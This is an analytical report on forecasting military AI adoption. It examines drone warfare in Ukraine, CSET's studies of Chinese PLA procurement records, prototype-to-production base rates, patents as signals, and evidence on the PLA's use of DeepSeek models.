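Earlier wars had arguably shown all of this. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Azerbaijan destroyed Armenian equipment with loitering munitions in 2020. Hammes, the Marine officer who had criticised network-centric warfare in 1998, argued in 2016 that small, smart and cheap weapons would give weaker forces capabilities once reserved for great powers. Shoigu, Russia's defence minister, said that troops had practised disabling a swarm of attack drones at Zapad-2021, five months before the invasion. Kostiuk and colleagues call the spread of drones partly a "natural evolution" of land warfare, given the technology available and the weakness of both air forces.

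Bendett disagrees, at least about Russia, and thinks it unlikely that anyone in its defence ministry could have predicted the drone war in Ukraine. A Russian forecast from January 2021 gives him some support. The analyst Vladimir Tuchkov warned that robots such as the Uran-9 would be "annihilated by artillery fire" in a major battle. Tuchkov was right to doubt the robots, but he expected artillery to destroy them, and by 2024 small drones were at least as dangerous to anything moving near the front.

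The casualty figures are harder to reconcile with the foreseeability argument. Drones caused fewer than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 per cent by 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Even a forecaster in 2021 who knew everything about the first ten months of the war would have had little reason to expect drones to overtake artillery. The change was partly due to a shortage of shells, which an analyst could not have predicted from the fighting in Mosul. When Congress held up American military aid during the battle of Avdiivka, Ukraine ran disastrously short of shells and used FPV drones for some of the tasks artillery would have done.

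It seems that a careful forecaster in 2021 should have been confident that both armies would attack with modified consumer drones in any large war, but could reasonably have given low odds to drones causing most of the casualties within four years.

### How far terminal guidance has spread

Most FPV drones still need a pilot until impact. On drones with terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target, and a small computer with a camera steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where terrain and jamming often break the radio link. Some versions only follow a patch of contrast in the image, while others use trained models that can distinguish a truck from a tree, so counts of "AI drones" depend heavily on the definition.

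In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI assisted with certain functions but that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, wrote in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that drones with AI assistance often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. If those figures hold generally, units have a strong reason to want the technology.

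Accounts differ on how widely terminal guidance has been adopted. New Geopolitics' *Ukraine’s DefTech at the End of 2025* drew on interviews and found it unevenly fielded, although one engineering team said it had moved from trials to mass production. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, says it has been widely adopted, starting with FPV drones in 2025. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, one Ukrainian developer says that both sides have autonomous capability but do not yet use it widely, while another says terminal guidance already exists. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as autonomy.

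Deliveries give a firmer minimum for estimates of adoption. In July 2026, according to Janes, the drone maker Skyfall and the software firm Auterion began supplying Ukraine with 50,000 German-funded FPV drones that have terminal guidance. The order is large by most armies' standards, but it would last about a week at the rate Ukraine was using drones in 2025.

Fibre-optic cable has meanwhile solved much of the jamming problem more simply than AI guidance. Fibre-optic drones are heavier, slower and harder to fly, but jamming doesn't affect them. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A forecaster who reasoned in 2023 that jamming would push both armies towards AI guidance had identified the right problem, but the National Guard, at least, has so far solved it mostly with cable.

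## The Chinese military's requests and contracts for AI

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders seldom see its AI systems at work and rely heavily on its purchasing records. In Ukraine, by contrast, analysts can check claims about a drone against wreckage, video and delivery figures. CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, has based four main studies on the PLA's records. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the aim as assessing what China is going to do before it acts. The records partly serve that aim because they show in detail what the PLA wants and whom it pays, but they contain very little about which systems ordinary units receive.

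| Records | Period | Number | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese contracts | April–November 2020 | 343 | 14 keywords, then removal of irrelevant hits |
| American and Chinese contracts | April–November 2020 | 300 and 119 | Purchases in seven areas of military AI |
| Chinese award notices | 2023–2024 | 2,857 | Hundreds of keywords and a language model, with a person settling disagreements |
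| Chinese tenders | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 | The same keyword and language-model method |

### What the PLA bought in 2020

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, started with 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defence firms published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards, of which 18,354 were public. They searched the names of the public contracts for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 irrelevant ones. "Learning", for instance, had matched military education as well as machine learning, and "robot" had matched ordinary machinery. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

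About a third of the 343 notices were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 63 were for intelligence and reconnaissance. It was often unclear whether a vehicle would fly itself or have a remote pilot, partly because Chinese defence engineers mix up the terms for "unmanned" and "autonomous". Prices appeared in 205 notices and averaged about $240,000. The cheapest purchase was a $1,300 alarm and the most expensive was a $3 million system for managing drone data.

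The five main services awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public equipment contracts, and state-owned firms, regional commands and research institutes awarded the rest. The services did award most of the AI contracts. A missile manufacturer may buy a sensor for a product it hopes to sell years before the army decides whether to buy that product, so an analyst should check the buyer's name before treating a contract as evidence of military demand.

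About a quarter of all the records were confidential or secret, including 52 per cent of the PLA's notices of requirements and 30 per cent of its requests for bids, but only 12 per cent of its award notices. A plausible reason is that the PLA has to describe a sensitive project to find a supplier, but can then sign the contract without announcing it. If so, the public awards leave out more sensitive work than the 12 per cent suggests.

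The study's best-known figure is an estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which CSET presents as a minimum. CSET multiplied the PLA's equipment budget, about $86 billion, by 1.9 per cent, which assumes that AI makes up the same share of spending as it does of contracts. But the equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft, and the AI contracts with known prices came to only about $50 million over eight months. Secret projects could mean the true figure is above $1.6 billion, but the method could equally have overestimated it. If CSET had kept all 523 keyword hits, the same calculation would have given about $2.5 billion.

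A later CSET study compared 119 Chinese contracts with 300 American ones from the same months of 2020. Both militaries were buying similar things, above all autonomous vehicles and reconnaissance tools. The American contracts went to 249 suppliers, only eight of which won three or more, and the Chinese contracts went to 102. A scatter of small Chinese contracts is therefore not by itself a sign of unusual urgency, since the Pentagon's contracts were spread in the same way. Universities won a larger share of the Chinese contracts, 14 per cent compared with 3 per cent of the American ones.

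Neither military seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though CSET warns that its data and method may have produced that result. The period was also unusual because the pandemic had disrupted suppliers everywhere. The two studies counted 343 and 119 Chinese contracts for the same eight months, so the total depends heavily on which buyers and purchases a researcher includes.

### Who won the contracts in 2023 and 2024

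McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, searched the award notices again using much broader criteria. They used a long list of Chinese keywords to find possible AI purchases, then classified each notice twice, once by the words in its title and once with a small OpenAI language model. Where the two results disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. They included anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that might run them, and the collection or labelling of data, but excluded medical equipment.

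The researchers examined the 338 winners, out of 1,560, that had at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The state-owned companies' contracts were larger, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the firms that reported no state ownership. CETC, the electronics group with the 96-drone swarm, won 90 contracts.

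These findings are good evidence about China's suppliers, which were the study's subject, but they are less useful for predicting what equipment military units will have. For example, Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016 that says it is not state-owned, won six of the AI-related contracts. It has also sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone that the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Those flights, rather than the award notices, are solid evidence that the force has fielded the drone.

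McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchasing from 2023 to 2024. They counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, although they report it as 16. The total value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. The comparison covers only eight months of each year because a batch of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing.

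Some of the growth in purchases since 2020 is surely real, but the published totals don't show how much, because the later studies used broader search terms. The first study found 343 contracts in about eight months of 2020, and purchases seem to have more than tripled since then. But the later keyword lists included words as general as "data", "server" and "simulation", which were not among the 14 terms used for 2020. The average price hardly changed, at about $256,000 for the notices that gave one.

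### What the tenders describe

The fourth study, by Probasco and colleagues, covers more than 9,000 tenders from 2023 and 2024, including the request for a system to control 80 aircraft. The researchers used the same model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals of the ones they analysed. They did not count requests by task or technique, because many were too vague to classify and others combined several tasks. Instead, they describe where effort was concentrated, such as in finding submarines, tracking ships and merging data from different sensors.

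Tenders are most useful for their descriptions of particular tasks. The PLA asked for software to translate Ukrainian documents and images, and for sonar analysis to help torpedoes home in on their targets. It asked for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages, and separately for tools to detect such fakes. One tender specified cameras that could identify a person from a photograph of the side of the face with up to 97 per cent accuracy. Speeches about "intelligentization", the PLA's word for modernising with AI, are less precise. An analyst can use the details in a tender to recognise the system later if it appears in an exercise report or a manufacturer's brochure.

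Budgets and deadlines also help forecasters. A project due in three to six months is probably an adaptation of something the supplier already has, because that is too little time to develop a major system such as a new fighter aircraft. A short deadline also lets forecasters check the outcome sooner. If a unit ordered a translation tool in March and has requested an upgrade or a maintenance contract by the following March, the first version was probably at least somewhat useful.

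Some of the requests look like routine purchases rather than experiments. One was for a security system with over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of smart translation glasses. Probasco and colleagues also found that the requirements for surveillance systems at military bases were strikingly similar. Near-identical orders from many bases suggest that the PLA has settled on a standard design, which is a better sign of fielding than a single request for something nobody has built. The tenders therefore justify a fairly confident forecast that Chinese bases will use face recognition at their gates.

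Other categories need more caution. Several space tenders used the word "algorithm", which could mean AI or ordinary orbital calculations. "Target detection" can mean finding something to attack or just picking out an object in an image. Many of the cyber tenders did not mention AI at all. The total includes these doubtful cases, which is sensible for a survey of ambitions but makes it a poor measure of how much AI the PLA is buying.

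The public tenders also miss the systems that would matter most in a war. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions the parade of September 2025, at which the PLA showed autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. These are major weapons, so a forecaster who used only the tenders would have missed them, despite listing plenty of software and sensors. A parade doesn't prove that a system has been fielded either, but a forecaster who also considered the parade could have included the aircraft.

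### Why awards divided by tenders is not a success rate

The 2,857 awards and 9,000 tenders date from the same two years, but the two collections do not follow the same projects. The ratio of awards to tenders, about 32 per cent, is therefore not the share of requests that succeeded.

The tender collection includes announcements that the PLA intends to buy something, requests for price quotations and formal invitations to bid. A single project can produce more than one of these. The award collection includes sole-source contracts, in which the buyer picks a supplier without a competition and may never have issued a tender. Some projects also have only their tender or their award inside the period. A tender from December 2024 would normally lead to an award in 2025, and some awards from early 2023 belonged to tenders from 2022. The award notices missing from the first four months of 2023 further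 lower the ratio of awards to tenders.

The ratio of contract awards to tender documents can differ greatly from the share of projects that led to a contract. Suppose the PLA starts 100 projects, publishes an announcement of intent and an invitation to bid for each, and awards contracts for 90 of them. Researchers find all 200 tender documents but only 60 of the award notices. They also find ten sole-source awards for other projects. The ratio is then 70 to 200, or 35 per cent, although 90 per cent of the original projects led to a contract.

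To calculate the real rate, a researcher would have to link each tender to its award, perhaps through the project numbers on some notices. That would give the share of requests that found a supplier, but not how many suppliers delivered something that worked.

The bidding data are also incomplete, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. They report that firms without state ownership won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, about the same share as state-owned companies. But each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders. If ten small firms bid and lost to an eleventh, most of the losers would be missing from the record, and small firms would seem more successful than they are.

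### Search terms, false bids and missing documents

All of these totals start with keyword searches, and PLA officials have a reason to use some of the keywords. Their leaders have told them to pursue intelligentization, so a purchasing officer may well call an ordinary alarm system "intelligent". An increase in contracts with that word in the title could mean more AI or just more willingness to use the label. In the 2020 study, a third of the hits were irrelevant even though the researchers had picked the search terms themselves.

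Keyword searches also miss purchases that buyers describe in other terms. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, covers Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It reports at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million, among purchases by universities and research institutions. Restricted Nvidia processors were often part of large orders that covered many products and sellers, so someone who judged those orders by their titles could easily have missed them.

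Suppliers to the PLA quite often submit falsified documents in their bids. 100 Trust, which had won some of the largest contracts for installing DeepSeek's language models, received a one-year ban from military procurement, which shows that the PLA sometimes checks its suppliers. An award notice shows that a supplier persuaded a purchasing office, but it is weaker evidence that the supplier is qualified when some suppliers invent their qualifications.

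Outsiders can't easily check CSET's work. The tenders from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers with questions to contact them. Outsiders therefore can't search the same collection with different keywords or see whether a quoted tender was typical.

The 2020 study is easier to examine, because the centre released all 343 contracts. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the supplier is known in 331 cases and the intended user in 232. The PLA had blanked out parts of some notices. Other researchers can use this file to check whether the 343 contracts concern AI, but they can't use it to find AI contracts that the keywords missed, because it leaves out the other 18,000 or so public awards.

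The tender findings rest on one CSET team's reading of a collection that nobody else can now assemble from the web, so a forecaster should be a little less confident in them. None of this suggests that the researchers have misdescribed the documents. They publish their keywords, and they had people check samples of the model's translations.

### Asking for chips and getting them

Probasco and colleagues left robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later papers. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick published some findings on chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They described hundreds of tenders from 2023 to 2026 for American-designed AI hardware and said a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing power was still to come. The promised analysis of autonomous vehicles matters more for forecasts of drone swarms, and without it the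 tenders give only scattered examples.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory issued a tender for 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which American law restricts, to model how objects appear to radio and infrared sensors. In 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million hours of supercomputer time from a supplier with Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick argue that such requests show that the PLA still wants American chips, against the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that the PLA could not rely on them. They could not assess from the documents how many of these chips the PLA uses.

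Other writers have been less careful to distinguish requests from purchases. The data company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named a particular AI chip. Its press release, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), says the PLA has been buying them "openly" for years. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* covers the same report but says that units "sought" the chips, and calls the records tenders. If the records are tenders, "sought" is the right word. That many requests could mean that the PLA is getting the chips it wants, or that it has to keep asking because suppliers fail to deliver.

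C4ADS has a firmer basis for saying that institutions "procured" chips, because it worked from contracts. Its count of 56 in six and a half months is a minimum, and it covers universities and research institutions, some of which obscured their ties to the military. That is still far fewer than a reader might expect from the number of requests.

### Acting on words or trying things out

Chinese leaders and strategists have talked for years about the importance of military AI, and Probasco and colleagues at CSET argue that the tenders show Beijing is now "backing up its words with concrete steps in technology acquisition". Unlike a speech, a tender takes up an official's time and commits an office to spending money. The requests also match China's known military problems, especially American submarines and satellites, so they do not look like a random collection of fashionable projects.

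The PLA may have moved since 2020 towards the uses of AI that its theorists recommended. The comparison with the Pentagon found little AI for command and control, whereas the tenders of 2023 and 2024 included many requests for decision-support software, which the theorists had long wanted. But the earlier figures came from awards and the later ones from requests, and CSET had changed its search method in between. The PLA may instead have been asking for such software all along without buying much.

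The same researchers give most of the reasons for a more modest reading. They regard many of the tenders as experiments, have no information on how well the systems perform, and leave the measurement of adoption to others. Their statement about backing up words concerns acquisition, and the evidence supports it. The Decoder's summary of their *Foreign Affairs* essay goes further and reports that the PLA "is testing" AI for a long list of uses, but a request for bids cannot show that a test has taken place.

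The 2023 and 2024 awards with known prices came to $535.5 million, about 0.1 per cent of China's reported military spending over the two years. This is strong evidence that the PLA was not equipping its forces with drones and vehicles through these contracts, since the money also had to cover many other purchases. It is much weaker evidence about software, because once a program that sorts satellite images works, the PLA can copy it to a hundred headquarters at little extra cost and without needing to publish another tender.

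On balance, the records show that the PLA is paying for experiments across a very wide range of tasks and has begun to buy a few mature products, such as base security systems, for regular use. Forecasters can be confident about the direction of the PLA's interest, but to predict what ordinary units will be equipped with, they need to know how often such experiments lead to adoption.

### From prototype to production

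Nobody has published that rate for China. The nearest substitute is a US figure from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that pays commercial firms to adapt their products for military use, usually through small, quick prototype contracts. DIU has reported that roughly half of its completed projects led to a production contract. GAO concluded in 2025 that DIU still lacked the performance goals and measures needed to judge its own progress, so this figure is rough.

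A rate of half also overstates the share of DIU projects that reach production, because the calculation leaves out projects that are unfinished or stopped early. If DIU started 100 projects, completed 60 and took 30 into production, it could truthfully report a rate of 50 per cent, although only 30 per cent of the projects it started had reached production. A production contract also doesn't guarantee that the military will field the system. The Pentagon had signed many contracts for Replicator when it missed its target of fielding thousands of drones.

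The American rate can be applied to China for a rough sense of scale. Suppose that the PLA requests 100 prototypes and signs contracts for 80. If suppliers complete 60 per cent of those, and half of the completed prototypes go into production, the result is 24 systems. Only the last of these three rates, the American one, is based on data. Even so, a tender alone should rarely lead to a forecast above even odds that a system will be fielded, because some candidates drop out at each step and fielding comes after production.

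There are reasons to think the true Chinese figure is lower. DIU normally starts a project only when part of the American military has a problem it wants solved and has agreed to take part. Many PLA purchases come from laboratories that want a study, a dataset or a batch of processors, and have no plan to produce anything. The purchase of 16 Nvidia chips, for example, has no production stage. DIU is also meant to bring in start-ups, whereas many PLA tenders exclude firms that have operated for less than three years.

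Other differences could lead an analyst to underestimate adoption. The PLA buys some products ready-made and can send them straight to units. Winning an open tender can also give a firm access to sole-source and invitation-only contracts, so its later work may not be publicly announced. The better a prototype does, the more likely its next contract is to be secret. An analyst who watches only public records could then see hundreds of prototypes with no follow-on contracts and wrongly conclude that they had all failed.

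For these reasons, the American rate is best used as a rough upper limit for one kind of Chinese purchase, a real prototype ordered by an operational unit. The odds should be much lower for a request from a university laboratory and higher for a large order of a product that other bases already use. The American rate is little help in estimating the odds for such an order.

Researchers may now be able to estimate a Chinese base rate. The 343 contracts from 2020 are six years old, long enough for most successful prototypes to have reached users. A researcher could take the 232 contracts with a named user and look for later purchases, maintenance contracts, training courses or exercise reports that mention the same system. The search would miss anything that had become secret, so it would give only a minimum, but that would still be better than borrowing a rate from the Pentagon.

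## Patents, papers and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek

Buyers issue tenders, while designers file patents and write technical papers. In China, many of these designers work for military universities or state arms makers. In 2025 all three kinds of record began to mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes large language models. DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025, and anyone could download it. Because the release date is clear, an analyst can compare how long the model took to appear in each kind of record. It appeared in tenders within weeks and in patents later.

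### From filing to publication

A patent application describes an invention and claims exclusive rights over it. China's patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. Examiners decide separately whether to grant the patent.

Some military applicants evidently do ask for early publication. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025) describes six patent applications on using language models for intelligence work, which PLA institutes and a research institute of the state arms maker Norinco filed between June and December 2024. All six were public when the study came out in June 2025. The patent office had already granted two of them, one to the PLA's National University of Defence Technology after four months and Norinco's after seven. Analysts therefore see some military work early because the applicants wanted it published, and may wait a year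 longer for the rest.

The most sensitive inventions may never appear in public patent records. China has a separate system for national defence patents, which it keeps out of the public register. The US government can also order inventors to keep an application secret, and several thousand such orders are in force.

Chinese patent counts need even more caution. Local governments subsidised applications for about two decades, and Beijing began ordering them to stop only in 2021. Patents also help academics win promotion and help firms qualify for a lower tax rate. A jump in filings may mean that engineers have found something promising, or that a city had money for subsidies.

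Norinco's patent application proposes training a language model on reports from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources, so that it can help with every step of intelligence work from planning to evaluation. Such a broad proposal reveals very little about which of these tasks the system can do, and it may do none of them, since a patent doesn't require a working machine. One of the PLA applications describes something more modest and more believable, a program that reads English-language websites and writes short news briefs in Chinese.

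### What researchers have tested

Analysts often count patents instead of reading them, on the theory that a surge in filings marks a rising technology. *Identification and Analysis of Technology Emergence Using Patent Classification*, a RAND report by Eusebi and Silberglitt, treats a rapid rise in applications under one classification as a signal that a technology is emerging and that industry accepts it. This is reasonable for civilian products, since a firm that pays for a patent usually hopes to sell something. But a weapon may have only one possible customer, and a large number of patents doesn't mean that customer will buy it.

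*Technological Emergence and Military Technology Innovation* (Schmid, 2023) looked for such bursts in about 300,000 technical terms from military patents granted between 1980 and 2019. Many terms took off suddenly between 1996 and 2008, but markedly fewer did in later years. A forecaster relying on that decline would have expected equipment to change slowly in the early 2020s and missed the first-person-view drones that transformed the war in Ukraine. Those drones were built largely from hobby parts that military patents were unlikely to cover.

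*Guns and butter* tries to measure this exchange between civilian and military technology using 116,097 defence patents published between 2012 and 2022. It counts the civilian patents that defence patents cite and the later patents that cite them. It finds that China can generate such exchanges on a large scale but has trouble doing so efficiently, while the United States is better at drawing on civilian technology for defence. Its author calls the measure noisy. An earlier article by Schmid found that military technologies spread at the same rate as civilian ones, according to Georgia Tech's summary, *Schmid's Article on Military Technology Diffusion Published in 'Defence and Peace Economics'*. Both studies use patents to track the spread of knowledge, not whether equipment reaches military units.

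The most direct test of patents as a forecasting tool appeared in October 2026, in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*. Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) studied 201,710 new technologies from American patents, counting a technology as new when a patent first combined two classification codes. They sorted the technologies by how often later inventors reused each combination over the next 20 years, then tried to predict the pattern of reuse from seven features visible in the first year. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the predictions scored 0.914.

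The year a technology appeared, used alone, scored 0.874, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the headline score's improvement over guessing. Yousef and colleagues think this mainly reflects changes over time in what people were patenting. Early patents do seem to contain some information about later ones, but much less than one would infer from the headline score. Yousef and colleagues also cite research from 2013 in which measures of an invention's later impact identified important inventions better than measures of its initial novelty. Forecasters, however, have to identify important inventions before that impact occurs.

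None of these studies used fielding as the outcome. Someone could check which inventions in the patents one army's laboratories filed in 2010 had reached its units by 2025, but no one seems to have published such a test.

### Counting the DeepSeek tenders

The best-known collection of DeepSeek tenders comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found "dozens" of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts.

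Dozens of notices mentioning DeepSeek is a small number for this platform, which they say posts around 25,000 notices a day. CSET's collection from 2020 averaged only about 270 a day, so the two groups must have counted different things. By either count, DeepSeek appeared in far fewer than one notice in a hundred.

Later coverage has exaggerated the number. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article from The Diplomat, refers to "hundreds" of tenders specifically about DeepSeek. The mistake probably comes from Cheung's statement to Reuters that he had read several hundred tenders in total.

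In the same week of October 2025, Reuters published its own review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. In the version BusinessWorld carried, a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in Jamestown's collection or confirm Cheung's finding that the PLA was turning to contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware. It also could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

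Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the figures make it look doubtful. The planners would have to assess a new scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, which no staff does, so the comparison seems designed to impress. The system's speed, more than 200 scenarios a second, also suggests that ordinary simulation software performed much of the assessment.

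Haver had searched similar records a few months earlier for Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence and so has some commercial interest in finding threats. She counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek by late May 2025, including repeated references to the same documents. The earliest document dated from February. She concluded that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models, but the documents show requests and purchases, which a stricter definition would not count as adoption. She also warns that sellers exaggerate, and says the records do not show whether the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence. Recorded Future keeps the procurement documents private, so outsiders can't check how she classified them.

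Three separate searches make it very likely that the tenders were real. They provide little evidence of what happened next, because all three drew on the PLA's own notices.

### The congressional report

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese AI models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the report, most of which concerns American businesses. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to the Huawei telephone equipment that Congress later paid to remove. The chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, which gives them a reason to choose the most alarming military notices, though not to invent any.

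Most of the notices they chose are more recent than those in the other collections. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), they include:

- an October 2024 request to run GLM, a model from the Chinese firm Zhipu, on a military office network;
- a January 2026 request for servers on which developers of an "intelligent command information system" could use DeepSeek and Qwen;
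- a May 2026 request for comments on running four Chinese model families on a network with no internet access;
- two July 2026 notices, one for help with medical records and one for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computer systems.

The cyber range made headlines because the buyer wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used the model. They also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. Prokerala notes that the report does not describe what the visitors discussed.

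In 2025 Reuters found twelve tenders for DeepSeek and one for Qwen, but three of the four notices from 2026 also accepted or required Qwen. Politicians selected those four notices, so they are not a representative sample, but they suggest that buyers had begun to treat the models as interchangeable. "The PLA will run language models on its internal networks by 2028" is therefore a safer forecast than one that names DeepSeek, because the PLA could replace DeepSeek's models without changing anything else.

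### What the technical papers are good for

Military researchers have written many papers in favour of DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau describe one from the National University of Defence Technology that claims DeepSeek's design takes about 40 per cent less energy to train than GPT-4-class models. Another paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the size comparison must rest on an estimate.

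The papers also disagree. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy think R1 is far too large for small unmanned vehicles and, in Jamestown's summary, prefer the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions are the same size. Either the experts or Jamestown confused the models, perhaps with the smaller versions of R1 that DeepSeek also released. Such a paper is weak evidence that anyone has a working system on a drone.

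Complaints are more informative, because researchers could hardly have discovered flaws like the following without trying something, if only in a laboratory. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese evaluations found uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and overly aggressive target assignments. But these evaluations' samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

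Papers and patents are also decent evidence of which tools researchers use, particularly when researchers would be embarrassed to admit using them. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's defence technology university and seven military-linked civilian universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, against 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing wants its institutions to rely on Chinese technology, so the applicants had no obvious reason to claim falsely that they used American hardware. Reuters could not tell whether the Nvidia chips had arrived before Washington restricted their export in 2022.

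A later Reuters investigation, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), found a similar dependence on American models. It reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese researchers used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own. According to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers and thinks the researchers want the larger models' reasoning in smaller ones that they can control and run locally. This is good evidence of a research method, but it doesn't show whether any of the smaller models were used outside the laboratory.

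### Does any combat unit rely on it?

The evidence is easier to judge when each item is matched with the furthest stage it supports: proposed, requested, contracted, installed or used.

| Item | Furthest stage supported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek for drone-swarm decisions, Beihang University patent | Proposed | BusinessWorld |
| DeepSeek for a cyber range | Requested | Prokerala |
| Servers for a command information system | Requested | Prokerala |
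| DeepSeek tools from private firms | Contracted | Cheung and Lau |
| Norinco P60, a self-driving support vehicle | Installed on a vehicle shown in public, by official accounts | BusinessWorld |
| Model for analysing public information, at two military universities | Installed, by the seller's account | Haver |
| DeepSeek in aircraft design at Shenyang | Used, by an engineer's account | Cheung and Lau |

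No item shows a combat unit relying on a language model. The only clear case of use is among aircraft designers. In May 2025, a senior engineer at a state aircraft institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek.

The P60 looks closest to battlefield use. Norinco unveiled it in February 2025, and officials presented it as an early example of DeepSeek's military value. R1 was only weeks old, so Norinco must have designed most of the vehicle before the model's release and probably added DeepSeek late, perhaps to interpret commands or plan routes. The vehicle can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but that does not show what the language model contributed.

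TRS, a Chinese software company that says it rebuilt its model on DeepSeek's, lists the two military universities and "multiple defense departments" as customers in its annual report. An annual report is somewhat better evidence than a brochure, because a company can get into trouble for misleading its investors, but it doesn't show how often the customers use the program.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a harder line on China, reported on 27 March 2025 that the PLA had deployed DeepSeek for non-combat purposes. This is consistent with the later requests for office software and medical records, and with how the Chinese police use DeepSeek. According to Cheung and Lau, the police mostly use it to draft documents and do other basic tasks, and more ambitious projects are still pilots.

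The lack of evidence from combat is only a weak sign that combat units don't use the models. Software leaves little physical evidence for outsiders to find, and the PLA would have good reason to hide a working targeting aid. A reasonable forecast would give high odds to routine use in translation, summaries and paperwork within a couple of years, and much lower odds to a brigade depending on a language model to choose targets. Use in targeting also depends on how much commanders are willing to delegate, which can't be determined from patents.

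### Why the patents came late

DeepSeek gives its models away as open weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. A military office with a suitable server can download them, disconnect the machine from the internet and start a trial the same day, without waiting for anything to be manufactured. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes ports and city governments adopting generative AI within two months of R1's release, and the PLA's first requests appeared about as quickly.

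Patents become public too slowly to keep up with the PLA's tenders. An application filed in February 2025 for a military use of R1 could have stayed unpublished until August 2026. By then the PLA had already asked about running four different model families on one network. Some applications appeared sooner, such as Beihang's 2025 filing, which Reuters could read by that October, but the tenders had already been public for months.

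Haver's study shows the delay. None of the six patent applications, as she describes them, uses a DeepSeek model. Engineers wrote the applications in 2024 and mostly named older models, such as Meta's Llama and Zhipu's ChatGLM. Someone who read only the applications in June 2025 would have concluded that the PLA was building on those older models, while its purchasing offices were asking for DeepSeek.

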